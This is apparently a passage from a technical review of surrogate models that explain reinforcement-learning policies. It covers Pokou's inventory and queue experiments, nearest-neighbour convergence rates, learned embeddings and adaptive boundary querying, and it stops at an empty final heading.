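SILVER treats each cluster of Shapley values as representing one action. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, explain that this fails with more than two actions because one state can be close to several clusters, so its position does not determine which action the policy takes. They therefore query the policy at each boundary state and record its action.

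In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has nine actions, their method produced one boundary point for each pair of actions, or only 36 points from 1,000 episodes. Each state is described by 16 features, so even a single linear formula has 17 coefficients. *ReShap*, a later paper by Qian, Zhao and a third researcher, fits its surrogates to every state the agent visited instead of selecting boundary points.

### Pokou's inventory and queue experiment

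Pokou's June 2026 paper compares the linear, neural and margin-weighted surrogates with nearest neighbours on seven inventory problems and four queue problems. In the inventory problems, the state consists of the stock (0 to 32) and a demand regime (0 to 24). The action is to order 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 units. Ordering, holding stock and running short all cost money, and running short costs the most. The variants change how demand depends on the regime and how much noise there is.

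For each problem, Pokou calculated the optimal policy and trained the surrogates on samples of 100 to 6,400 states labelled with the optimal action. The whole procedure was repeated with 15 random seeds. These are the averages, with disagreement counted over all states equally:

| Surrogate | Inventory: disagreement | Inventory: value gap | Queue: disagreement | Queue: value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
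| Margin-weighted network | 0.83% | 0.010 | 0.03% | 0.001 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98% | 0.015 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| Neural network | 1.17% | 0.008 | 0.38% | 0.004 |
| Linear scores | 4.08% | 0.099 | 1.48% | 0.030 |

The two best surrogates for inventory differ by about one state out of 825, which is less than the variation between seeds. The plain network had the smallest value gap there despite making more errors than the margin-weighted one, but this difference is also within the noise. The paper sometimes calls its value gap a "value-gap bound", so the figures may not be directly measured losses.

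Pokou also sorted the states by action margin and found that the errors of all four surrogates were concentrated where the margin was small. This fits the loss decomposition described earlier, in which mistakes at small margins add little to the loss.

### Close to a lookup table

The nearest-neighbour results are less impressive than they look. The inventory problems have 825 states and the queue problems 651, so a sample of 6,400 contains each state about eight or ten times on average. If Pokou drew the states uniformly, this is the share of states that appears in a sample at least once:

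| Sample size | Inventory | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 14% |
| 400 | 38% | 46% |
| 1,600 | 86% | 91% |
| 6,400 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The paper lists the size of the nearest-neighbour model as 6,400 records, so the main results seem to come from the largest sample. With that many records, the surrogate can look up nearly every state. The zero disagreement rate on the queue therefore shows that the lookup works, but it gives almost no evidence of how well nearest neighbours predict actions in states that weren't recorded.

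The inventory disagreement rate, by contrast, is puzzlingly high. Uniform sampling would leave out only a third of a state on average, so looking up the others would give a rate below 0.05%. The reported 0.98% is equivalent to about eight wrong states. Pokou may have sampled the states unevenly, or the program may not have given exact matches all the weight, but the paper describes neither. It also doesn't report $k$, whose value has little effect when nearly every query has an exact match but a large effect with 100 records.

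Smaller samples would be a better test. The paper plots how disagreement falls with sample size for one inventory problem. Nearest neighbours and the margin-weighted network did well with moderate samples, while the plain network improved more steadily. But the disagreement rate still counts stored states along with new ones, and counting only the states missing from each sample would have separated recall from prediction.

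The linear result is more informative, because a surrogate with three parameters can't memorise 651 decisions. It was wrong in only about ten queue states, so the optimal boundary must be nearly straight. For inventory, the linear surrogate needed 15 parameters, three for each of the five actions, and was wrong in about 34 states. A user could reasonably prefer either surrogate to thousands of records if the analyst also listed the states where it fails.

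Optimal policies are probably an easy test, however, since a trained network's map may be less regular. The experiment did not include a trained network, but the linear surrogate would probably lose more accuracy on one than nearest neighbours would, because linear scores could not reproduce an isolated pocket in the map, whereas nearest neighbours could if the records covered it.

Pokou also compares the surrogates with three methods that learn action values from rewards. Those methods chose a non-optimal action in 21% to 62% of inventory states and in 12% to 13% of queue states. The comparison is uneven because the surrogates trained on the correct answers, while the other methods had to find them. If the tabular method had a budget of 6,400 updates, it updated each of its 4,125 inventory values fewer than twice on average. The comparison also has little relevance to explanation, where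 a trained policy can already supply the labels.

### Judging a policy beforehand

An analyst would like to know whether a policy suits a simple surrogate before building one. Pokou defines several measures of how complicated a policy's map is. On a grid, two states are neighbours if they differ by one step in one variable. The normalised boundary length is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the policy chooses different actions,

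$$L = \frac{\text{neighbouring pairs with different actions}}{\text{all neighbouring pairs}}.$$

The boundary-state fraction is the share of states with at least one such neighbour. The number of region components is the number of connected pieces in the action regions. Pokou's later paper (September 2026) divides this number by the number of actions and calls the result the fragmentation index.

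These are the values for the first queue controller, for the same controller with one isolated rejection added deep inside the admit region, and for an absurd controller that alternates like a chessboard:

| Measure | Straight boundary | One isolated rejection | Chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary length | 2.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Boundary-state fraction | 6.5% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Region components | 2 | 3 | 651 |
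| Fragmentation index | 1 | 1.5 | 325.5 |

The isolated rejection barely changes the boundary length but adds a component, so the number of components is the better sign that linear scores will miss something.

Boundary length is more useful for predicting how well nearest neighbours will do. If a state is missing from the records and the surrogate copies the action of a random neighbour, it is wrong about 2.8% of the time. A uniform sample of 1,600 would miss about 56 of the queue's states. If each of those had a stored neighbour, the surrogate would get only one or two wrong. Nearest neighbours can therefore do well on a map this simple long before the records cover every state.

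Halving the grid spacing roughly halves the boundary length even if the policy is the same, so comparisons make sense only on the same grid. A short boundary need not be straight. A square block of rejections surrounded by admissions has a short boundary and only two components, but no pair of linear scores can reproduce it. The measures also count all states equally, however rarely the policy visits them. Pokou's later paper adds a "boundary complexity", which counts the pairs of actions whose regions touch. With two actions, this is 1 for both the straight boundary and the chessboard, so it doesn't distinguish them.

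Calculating the measures exactly requires the action in every state, and an analyst who already has every action no longer needs a surrogate for prediction. But boundary length is easy to estimate with query access. The analyst picks random pairs of neighbouring states, queries both states in each pair and counts how often the actions differ. If they differ in 14 of 500 pairs, the estimate is 2.8%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 4.6%. The number of components is much harder to estimate, since a sample can easily miss a small one.

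An analyst who has only a log of the policy's behaviour can use measures from the general study of classification. One is N1, the fraction of borderline points. To calculate it, the Python library *problexity* (2022) joins all the records into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then divides the number of links between records with different actions by the number of records. The survey *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) defines another measure, N3, as the error rate when each record's action is predicted from its nearest neighbour among the others.

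N3 estimates the disagreement rate of a nearest-neighbour surrogate with $k = 1$. In a policy's log, this estimate can be far too low, because the nearest record is often from the same episode one step earlier, when the policy usually took the same action. The analyst should therefore exclude a record's whole episode when predicting that record. N3 can also be too high. *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* found very high nearest-neighbour error rates in data sets with only two or three points, even though a straight line separated the classes. With only one admission and one rejection on record, the error is always 100%. The same study compared easy, harder and randomly labelled data sets, and no single measure separated the three groups completely.

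Little direct evidence shows that Pokou's measures predict which policies suit a surrogate. The June paper defines the measures but reports no values for its eleven problems, and leaves prediction to future work. The September paper tests one boundary-reconstruction method, which chooses its queries adaptively, on regular and deliberately irregular policies. With about 22,000 queries each, the disagreement rate was 0.004% for the regular policies and 18.6% for the irregular ones. In a separate comparison, a measure of topological complexity was 8 for regular policies and 45 for irregular ones.

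These policies were synthetic and came from the two extremes of regularity. The method assumes orderly boundaries, so it was bound to do poorly without them. Pokou did not run nearest neighbours on the irregular policies, so it is unclear whether they would have done any better. The results also don't show how irregular a policy can become before a boundary-based surrogate stops being useful, and many trained networks may lie between the two extremes.

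## How many samples does a nearest-neighbour surrogate need as state variables are added?

Pokou's nearest-neighbour surrogate of the queue had 6,400 samples for 651 states, so it could look up nearly every decision. Adding eight state variables with 21 values each would create about 25 trillion states, and 6,400 samples would cover fewer than one in three billion of them. The surrogate would then have to predict almost every action from other states, and its accuracy would depend on how far those states are from the current one.

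### The limit for a deterministic policy

This analysis assumes a deterministic policy, a surrogate with $k = 1$, and $d$ state variables scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that the states fill a unit cube. For each state $s$, $b(s)$ is the distance to the decision boundary, measured to the nearest state where the policy chooses a different action. Dasgupta and So (2023) build their analysis in *Online nearest neighbor classification* on this distance. The surrogate can be wrong at $s$ only if the nearest stored state is at least $b(s)$ away, because any closer state has the same action as $s$.

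The next step is to find how far away the nearest stored state usually is. A ball of radius $r$ has volume $v_d r^d$, where $v_d$ is 3.14 for two variables, 2.55 for ten and 0.0019 for 24. If the analyst draws $n$ states independently and uniformly, the ball contains $n v_d r^d$ of them on average. The nearest one typically lies at the radius where this number reaches about 1. Ignoring the edges of the cube, its average distance is

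$$\bar{r} = \Gamma\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{d}\right)(n v_d)^{-1/d}.$$

The factor with $\Gamma$, the gamma function, is always between 0.88 and 1, so $\bar{r}$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$.

Finally, the states within a distance $r$ of a boundary with area $A$ (or length $A$, with two variables) form a band with a volume of about $2Ar$. The disagreement rate is therefore at most about $2A\bar{r}$. As long as $A$ is finite, this bound also shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 4 times as many for two variables, 1,024 for ten, and about 16.8 million for 24.

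The limit is pessimistic, because the nearest stored state often lies on the same side of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the surrogate errs only when the step to the nearest stored state carries it across. The disagreement rate is then $A$ times the average length of that step measured at right angles to the boundary. These are the results for a flat boundary through the middle of the cube, where $A = 1$:

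| Variables | Samples | Average distance to the nearest sample | Typical difference in each variable | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 1% of its range | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 14% of its range | 11% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 7% of its range | 5.6% |
| 24 | 1,000,000 | 0.71 | 15% of its range | 12% |

The edges of the cube make the true distances and disagreement rates somewhat higher than estimated, especially with 24 variables. A boundary that folds back and forth has a larger area, which raises the disagreement rate in proportion. The surrogate would need about 32 trillion samples to reach 1% disagreement with ten variables.

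The fourth column matters to the user because it shows how much even the closest precedent differs from the current state. With ten variables and 1,000 samples, the difference is typically 14% of the range in every variable. For the queue, that would be about four jobs and three steps of the arrival regime, plus comparable differences in the other eight variables.

The calculation assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. Dasgupta and So prove a rate under weaker assumptions, in which an adversary can change the distribution at every step but cannot concentrate it too heavily on any small region. If $d > 1$ and the boundary has finite area, the share of mistakes after $T$ steps shrinks at least roughly as fast as $T^{-1/(d+1)}$.

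Without that restriction, more samples may not help at all. In their example, the policy's action changes at zero and the states are $-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{9}, -\tfrac{1}{27}$ and so on. Each state's nearest predecessor is on the other side of zero, so the surrogate is wrong every time. Real logs are less extreme, but a queue controller that admits jobs up to a limit can keep the queue near that limit, where the surrogate makes most of its errors.

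### When a vote does better

A larger $k$ can improve on these numbers if the boundary is nearly flat across the whole neighbourhood, because most neighbours then usually lie on the same side as the query point. In the example with ten variables and 1,000 samples, an equal vote among 25 neighbours lowers the disagreement rate from 11% to about 4%.

A rough calculation suggests that for a smoothly curved boundary, disagreement shrinks as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ if $k$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/(d+2)}$. With ten variables, halving the disagreement then takes 64 times as many samples, instead of 1,024 times as many. The disadvantage, as described earlier, is that a vote erases small isolated regions.

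### Distances become alike

With many variables, the closest samples are also not much closer than the others. The average distance between two random states in the cube is 0.52 with two variables, 1.27 with ten and 1.98 with 24. The standard deviation stays at about 0.24, because many separate differences contribute to each distance and partly average out. It is therefore almost half the average distance with two variables, but only an eighth with 24.

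The distances to the nearest neighbours also become more alike as variables are added. With two variables, the tenth-nearest sample is on average 3.5 times as far away as the nearest, but with ten variables it is only 1.3 times as far, and with 24 only 1.1 times. Inverse-distance weighting then gives all ten neighbours nearly equal weight. Slightly rescaling one variable can also change which sample is nearest.

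Adding irrelevant variables makes the surrogate less faithful even though the policy stays the same. In the flat-boundary example, suppose the policy switches actions when the first variable passes 0.5 and ignores all the others. With 1,000 samples, the disagreement rate would be 0.05% if the analyst stored only the first variable, 1% with one irrelevant variable added, and 11% with nine added.

With nine irrelevant variables, nine-tenths of the squared distance has nothing to do with the decision. The nearest sample differs from the current state by 0.11 on average in the variable that matters, compared with 0.33 for a sample picked at random. Even the 25-neighbour vote has an error of 4%, about 80 times its error without the irrelevant variables.

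An analyst who can query the policy can look for such variables by changing one at a time and checking whether the action changes. If changing a variable never changes the action across many varied states, the analyst can probably drop it. This check is less reliable when two variables matter only in combination.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Cover and Hart's result of 1967 is the best known, and it covers stochastic policies as well. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that the policy admits a job in state $s$. A surrogate that always predicted the more likely action would still be wrong about the policy's next action with probability

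$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\min(\eta(s),\, 1 - \eta(s))\right].$$

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, restate the theorem with its assumptions. The samples are independent, and every state that can occur either has a positive probability of its own or is a point where $\eta$ is continuous. As $n$ grows, the expected error with $k = 1$ then approaches

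$$\mathbb{E}\left[2\eta(s)(1 - \eta(s))\right] \le 2R^*(1 - R^*).$$

If $k$ also grows without limit but $k/n$ shrinks to zero, the error approaches $R^*$. For a controller that admits with probability 0.6 in every state, the limit is 48% with one neighbour and 40% with growing $k$. For a deterministic policy, both limits are zero because $R^*$ is zero. The policy's $\eta$ jumps at the boundary, but this doesn't change the limits if the boundary states together have zero probability.

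The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its limits don't depend on the number of state variables. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove a bound for a finite number of samples $n$. For a deterministic policy with two actions, they consider the neighbourhood around each state that contains a share $p$ of the probability. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the disagreement rate is at most $\delta$ plus the probability of states whose neighbourhood includes both actions. The share $p$ is a small multiple of $1/n$, and the bound is tightest with one neighbour ($k = 1$). The bound counts every state with a mixed neighbourhood as an error, so it doesn't account for the benefit of voting near a flat boundary.

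With 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is about 2.3%. For the flat boundary with two variables, the bound then guarantees a disagreement rate of at most 18%, although the typical rate is 1%. With ten variables, every neighbourhood of that size reaches the boundary, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Convergence can be much faster if the policy's states never come near the boundary. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, prove that the error can fall exponentially with $n$ when, for example, a gap containing no states separates the two actions. A surrogate with $k = 1$ is then wrong only if no sample lies within the gap's width of the current state. But the number of samples needed before the exponential decline begins still depends on the number of variables. For a gap of width 0.2, a few dozen samples are enough with two variables, while ten variables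 need several million.

### Rates for stochastic policies

When a policy's action probabilities change gradually, the main theorems make three assumptions:

1. The probability $\eta$ is smooth, meaning that $|\eta(s) - \eta(s')|$ is at most a constant times $\lVert s - s' \rVert^{\beta}$.
2. States with nearly equal action probabilities are uncommon, so the probability that $\eta$ is within $t$ of one half, without being exactly one half, is at most a constant times $t^{\alpha}$.
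3. The density of states stays between two positive constants wherever states occur.

Under these assumptions, Audibert and Tsybakov construct a classifier whose excess error, meaning its error above $R^*$, is at most a constant times

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}.$$

They also prove a matching lower bound when $\alpha\beta \le d$, so no method can achieve a better exponent for all policies that satisfy the assumptions. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that nearest-neighbour voting reaches the same rate if $k$ grows in proportion to $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. In the smooth stochastic case, switching to another surrogate therefore doesn't remove the slow convergence with many state variables without stronger assumptions.

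For a deterministic policy with a flat boundary and ten state variables, a linear surrogate has only 11 parameters and would need on the order of 1,000 samples to reach 1% disagreement, whereas nearest neighbours with $k = 1$ need trillions.

The value gap can also shrink faster than the disagreement rate. Pokou considers a surrogate of an optimal two-action policy that errs only where the action margin is at most $\varepsilon$, and shows that the value gap is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ if the share of the surrogate's states with such margins is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. If action values change gradually, the margin at a wrongly predicted state is at most proportional to the distance to the nearest sample, so the value gap shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/d}$.

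The table shows how many times more samples it takes to halve each quantity. For the stochastic policies, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which describes probabilities that cross one half at a steady slope.

| Quantity | Rate | 2 variables | 10 variables | 24 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policy, $k = 1$: disagreement rate | $n^{-1/d}$ | 4 | 1,024 | 16.8 million |
| Deterministic optimal policy, $k = 1$: value gap | $n^{-2/d}$ | 2 | 32 | 4,096 |
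| Stochastic policy: disagreement with its more likely action | $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ | 16 | 4,096 | 67.1 million |
| Stochastic policy: excess error in predicting its next action | $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ | 4 | 64 | 8,192 |

The third row leaves out a logarithmic factor. Excess error falls faster than disagreement because most mistakes occur where the two actions are almost equally likely, so predicting the less likely one adds little error. An analyst who wants to know where the policy's preference changes needs the slower rate, which is the one for disagreement.

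### When the visited states have fewer dimensions

A nearest-neighbour surrogate can need far fewer samples than the number of state variables suggests. A walking robot may have 24 state variables, but a regular gait repeats the same cycle of positions, so the visited states stay close to a loop. The number of dimensions that the visited states fill is called their intrinsic dimension.

Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proves that this smaller number determines how quickly the error falls as samples are added when nearest neighbours predict a numerical output, such as a steering angle. The local dimension around a state is at most $d$ if, for some constant $C$, shrinking a ball centred on that state to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its radius leaves at least $\epsilon^d/C$ of its probability. The surrogate can be built without knowing $d$, which can vary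 from state to state.

The theorem assumes independent samples and an average action that changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. The squared error in state $s$ is then, with high probability, at most a term proportional to $1/k$ plus

$$2\lambda^2 r^2 \left(\frac{3Ck}{n\,\mu(B(s,r))}\right)^{2/d},$$

where $\mu(B(s,r))$ is the probability of the ball of radius $r$ around $s$. The first term comes from randomness in the actions and vanishes for a deterministic policy. With random actions, the best choice of $k$ gives a squared error of roughly $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, and Kpotufe proves that no method can do better in general.

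The same idea applies to a finite set of actions, because the earlier derivation depends only on how quickly the distance to the nearest sample shrinks. *Minimax rates for cost-sensitive learning on manifolds with approximate nearest neighbours* (2018) studies classification on curved surfaces of low dimension. According to *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026), the distance to the $k$th neighbour scales as $(k/n)^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, even if the states do not form a smooth surface. If a robot's states have an intrinsic dimension of 3, halving the disagreement rate takes 8 times as many samples instead of 16.8 million times as many.

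An analyst can estimate the intrinsic dimension by doubling the number of stored states and measuring how much the average distance to the nearest sample falls. A 21% fall indicates three dimensions, and a 3% fall indicates about 24. As with the N3 measure, the comparison should exclude states from the same episode.

The estimate may change with more data. If every sensor adds a little noise, the states fill all 24 dimensions at scales smaller than the noise. Once the nearest-sample distance falls to that scale, adding samples reduces it only at the slower rate for 24 variables.

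The theorems can also require very large samples. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves the faster rate for states on a smooth surface, but only when $k$ is at least $2^8 D \log^2(4/\delta) \log n$, where $D$ is the full number of variables. With 24 variables, a million samples and $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ would have to be at least 1.6 million, which is more than the number of samples. Nearest neighbours may still work well in this case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

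### Rarely visited states

Kpotufe's bound gets worse where $\mu(B(s,r))$ is small, that is, where the policy seldom visits the neighbourhood of $s$. If the policy visits one region 1,000 times less often than another, the analyst needs 1,000 times as many samples to find equally close precedents there. With the same number of samples, the nearest precedent there is about 32 times as far away if the state has two variables, but only 1.3 times as far if it has 24, because precedents are then distant everywhere.

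Rare states also slow the average rate of convergence. Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the best possible exponent falls from $\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)$ to $\beta(1+\alpha)/((2+\alpha)\beta+d)$ if the density isn't assumed to stay above a positive constant. With ten variables and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, halving the excess error then takes about 91 times as many samples instead of 64.

This is still an average over the policy's own states, so a rare state barely affects it. A robot that walks normally in 9,999 states out of 10,000 may most need explaining in the one where it stumbles. Its state then leaves the gait's usual loop, so the gait's low intrinsic dimension no longer helps. An analyst can query such states deliberately if a simulator can produce realistic ones. Choosing queries adaptively can also reduce the number of samples needed near a boundary.

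### Learned embeddings

Camera images have thousands of variables, so nearest-neighbour methods depend on an encoder that places similar situations close together. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, tested this with a robot that opened cabinet doors. Their method, VINN, trained an encoder on images without using the actions, then averaged the actions of the nearest frames from 71 human demonstrations, weighting each in proportion to $e^{-\text{distance}}$.

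These are the results of 30 trials on the three cabinets from the demonstrations:

| Method | Handle grasped | Door opened |
|---|---|---|
| VINN | 80% | 80% |
| Neural network on the same embeddings | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, encoder without training on the robot's images | 20% | 0% |
| Neural network trained directly on images | 0% | 0% |

The encoder accounted for the difference in performance between the two nearest-neighbour versions. Yet their mean squared errors on recorded test actions were close, at 0.092 for VINN and 0.098 for the version without extra training. As in the distillation benchmarks, copies with similar average errors produced very different results when they ran the system.

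The paper also reports 40% success in "novel scenes", averaged over three versions of a familiar cabinet with parts covered, with ten trials each. VINN opened the door in 70% of trials with the signs and handle covered, 50% with one storage bin also covered, and none with both bins covered. The network using the same embeddings succeeded in 10%, 0% and 0%, though it had done slightly better than VINN on the uncovered cabinet.

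VINN copied people, not a black-box policy, so its results show that nearest neighbours can work on embeddings but not how faithfully they would reproduce a network. Its encoder, a ResNet-50 without the last layer, represents each image by 2,048 numbers, so the method's success with so few demonstrations can't be due to a small number of variables. The embeddings of door-opening scenes probably have a much lower intrinsic dimension, although Pari and colleagues did not measure it.

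The method assumes that similar observations call for similar actions, as *DiffClone* (2024), a later paper on robot imitation, notes. An encoder can break this assumption by discarding information that the policy uses. VINN's encoder learned to give similar outputs for differently coloured versions of the same image, including greyscale ones. For a driving policy, such training might give red and green traffic lights similar embeddings. If the policy takes different actions in two states that have the same embedding, the surrogate will get at least one of them wrong, however many samples it stores.

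ProtoX, described earlier, uses the recorded actions to train its encoder, which reduces this risk for actions in the records. The 2026 retrieval method that adapts each neighbour's action reduces the error from distant neighbours. Neither of these later methods guarantees anything about situations that the records don't cover.

### Local linear rules

If actions are numbers that change smoothly with the state, fitting a linear formula in each neighbourhood takes fewer samples than copying the nearest action. Copying gives an error proportional to the distance $r$ to the nearest sample. A linear formula also captures the slope, so the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to $r^2$, which shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$ for $n$ samples and $d$ state variables. With ten variables, halving the error then takes 32 times as many samples, compared with 1,024 times as many for copying.

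But each formula needs at least $d + 1$ records (25 for 24 variables), and more if the actions are random. Near a sudden change of action, the formula may blend the two sides into an action the policy never takes. In a rarely visited region, it may extrapolate far beyond the records it was fitted to. Deproost and colleagues deliberately overfit the formula in each Voronoi cell and rely on new cells to handle new data, which works only where new data arrive.

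### Tests with many variables

Pokou's nearest-neighbour surrogates had only two state variables. Deproost and colleagues used up to 24, in BipedalWalker, but their cells contained linear formulas and they did not measure fidelity. Liu and colleagues measured the fidelity of a nearest-neighbour surrogate in *StarCraft II*. In the larger battle, it was about as faithful as the other methods.

None of these studies varied the number of state variables while keeping the policy the same, so they do not test the rates above. An analyst could test those rates on the queue by adding one random variable at a time to the recorded states, leaving the controller unchanged, and measuring the disagreement rate on fresh states after each addition.

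## Does querying near the decision boundaries reduce the number of samples needed?

Most randomly drawn states lie far from any decision boundary, where the analyst could have guessed the policy's action from neighbouring states. An analyst who can query the policy can instead use earlier answers to choose each new state, so that most queries fall near a boundary. This approach, called active learning or adaptive querying, greatly reduces the number of samples needed when there are one or two state variables. With many variables, it reduces the number enough to be practical only if the boundary has a very simple shape.

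### Bisection

If a deterministic policy chooses different actions in two states, its action must change somewhere on the line between them. To find the change, the analyst queries the midpoint, keeps a half whose ends have different actions, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so 20 queries shrink it to about a millionth of its starting length. Randomly sampling states on the same line would take about two million queries to narrow the interval that much.

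The first queue controller admits a job whenever the queue length plus 0.7 times the arrival regime is at most 24. In regime 10, it admits a job when the queue is empty and rejects one when 30 jobs are waiting. Queries at 15, 22, 18, 16 and 17 jobs return admit, reject, reject, admit and admit, so the limit is 17. Including the queries at 0 and 30 jobs, finding this limit takes seven queries. Repeating this for all 21 regimes takes at most 147 queries and reproduces all 651 decisions.

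But this works only if the action changes once in each regime. Suppose the controller also rejects at exactly 5 jobs in regime 10. None of the seven queries tests that state, so the surrogate wrongly admits there. An isolated rejection at 15 jobs causes more errors. Bisection then searches below 15, finds admissions at 7, 11, 13 and 14, and reports a limit of 14, so the surrogate wrongly rejects at 16 and 17 jobs.

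Adaptive querying needs many queries to find a small isolated region, because queries outside the region don't reveal where it is. If the region fills a share $p$ of the state space, the analyst needs about $3/p$ random queries for a 95% chance of hitting it. To completely rule out isolated rejections in the queue, the analyst has to query all 651 states.

### From lines to a curve

With two continuous variables, the analyst can bisect along several parallel lines and join the boundary points found. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes a similar strategy by Castro and Nowak that divides the space into cells, finds the boundary on one line per cell, and extends it across the cell.

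The error then comes from the width of the final brackets and the bending of the curve between the lines. If the lines are a distance $h$ apart and the curve's second derivative is at most $M$, joining the points with straight segments adds an error of at most $Mh^2/8$. For a unit square with 11 lines, $h = 0.1$ and $M = 1$, this error is at most 0.00125, so there is little point in making more than about ten bisection queries on each line.

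That takes 132 queries, including both ends of each line, and gives a disagreement rate below 0.2%. A nearest-neighbour surrogate with 132 random samples would disagree with the policy in about 3% of states.

The 0.2% limit assumes that no region lies entirely between the lines. A round region of diameter 0.09 would fit there, and missing it would add 0.6 percentage points to the error.

### Walking along the boundary

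Once the analyst has found one point on the boundary, it is cheaper to follow the boundary than to start again on every line. Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*, do this for black boxes with two inputs and two possible outputs. Their method, EDGE, works as follows:

1. Find one point on each side of the boundary, and bisect until the two are less than $\varepsilon$ apart.
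2. Draw a circle of radius $\varepsilon$ around each point, and query one of the two places where the circles cross.
3. Replace the old point on the same side as the new one, and repeat in the same direction.
4. Stop on returning to the start. If the walk reaches the edge of the domain, follow the edge until the output changes again.

Away from the edge, each new point is exactly $\varepsilon$ from a point with the other output, so it must lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The number of queries grows with the boundary's length divided by $\varepsilon$. A full grid needs a number of queries proportional to the area divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

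The queue's limit falls by at most one job from each regime to the next, so after seven queries in the first regime, two in each of the other 20 are enough, for a total of 47 queries instead of 147.

Goutham and colleagues compared EDGE with a full grid and with an adaptive classifier, a support vector machine that repeatedly queries points on its own predicted boundary. They gave the classifier the same number of queries as EDGE. These are the results for three standard test functions with $\varepsilon = 0.05$:

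| Function | Queries: EDGE | Queries: grid | Boundary error: EDGE | Boundary error: grid | Boundary error: adaptive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 1,948 | 58,081 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.600 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2,262 | 94,221 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.530 |
| Beale | 1,903 | 67,721 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.374 |

EDGE needed 30 to 42 times fewer queries than the grid to reach about the same accuracy. The adaptive classifier did much worse, although it also concentrated its queries near the boundary. In a run on the Beale function, the classifier's first fit predicted three separate boundaries in the wrong places, and later queries only partly corrected this.

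EDGE has not solved the problem for reinforcement learning. The circles restrict it to two variables, and the tests used mathematical functions and a small power grid instead of trained policies. The walk also follows one connected boundary, so it would miss an isolated rejection in the queue.

### Pokou's experiment

The largest test on policies is in Pokou's September 2026 paper, which uses synthetic policies. Pokou drew smooth, ordered boundaries on a square with sides of length 2 and assigned an action to each region, without solving a decision problem or training a network. The main experiment used five families of such policies, each with 30 random seeds, and the baseline policies had four actions.

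The adaptive method searched for changes in the action near its current estimate of each boundary, then used bisection to locate them. It represented each boundary by 240 sections and used at most 22 bisection steps per point. The uniform method queried random states and reconstructed the boundaries from changes in the recorded actions. Pokou tested both methods on 100,000 new states.

The boundary error in the table is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on either boundary, true or estimated, to the nearest point on the other. The last column, which is not from the paper, estimates the disagreement rate of a nearest-neighbour surrogate with $k = 1$ and uniform samples, assuming three boundaries, each as long as a side of the square.

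| Query budget | Boundary error: adaptive | Boundary error: uniform | Disagreement: adaptive | Disagreement: uniform | Disagreement: nearest neighbours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.417 | 2.5% | 27.0% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.699 | 1.9% | 31.5% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.219 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.024 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.015 | 0.004% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

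Adaptive querying clearly does better than the uniform baseline at every budget, but how much better is less certain because that baseline is weak. At a budget of 1,000, its disagreement rate was 26 times lower than the baseline's, but it would be only about six times lower than that of nearest neighbours. At 100,000, using nearest neighbours as the baseline would reduce the advantage from about 210 times to about 75.

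The baseline's uniform error also rises unexpectedly, from 0.417 to 0.699, between budgets of 100 and 200, although the paper states that the boundary error falls steadily as queries are added. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline hardly improves at the largest budgets, perhaps because its resolution is fixed at 240 sections, a limit that a nearest-neighbour surrogate does not have.

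The budgets are only nominal. From a budget of 200 upwards, the adaptive boundary errors closely match the side length of 2 after repeated halving. The last one, for example, is $2/2^{15} = 0.000061$. The program therefore seems to have set the number of bisection steps from the budget. In a separate table, the paper lists a nearly identical disagreement rate with only about 22,000 actual queries. If the uniform method did use all 100,000, the adaptive method used less than a quarter as many.

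The adaptive method reduced disagreement only to 18.6% on the irregular policies mentioned earlier, which were lookup tables, chessboards and random labels. The paper does not give separate results for each type. Nearest neighbours might do better on some of them. For example, 22,000 uniform samples should give a disagreement rate of about 3% on an 8 × 8 chessboard, because nearest neighbours need only enough samples in each square.

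### Does the difficulty depend only on the boundary?

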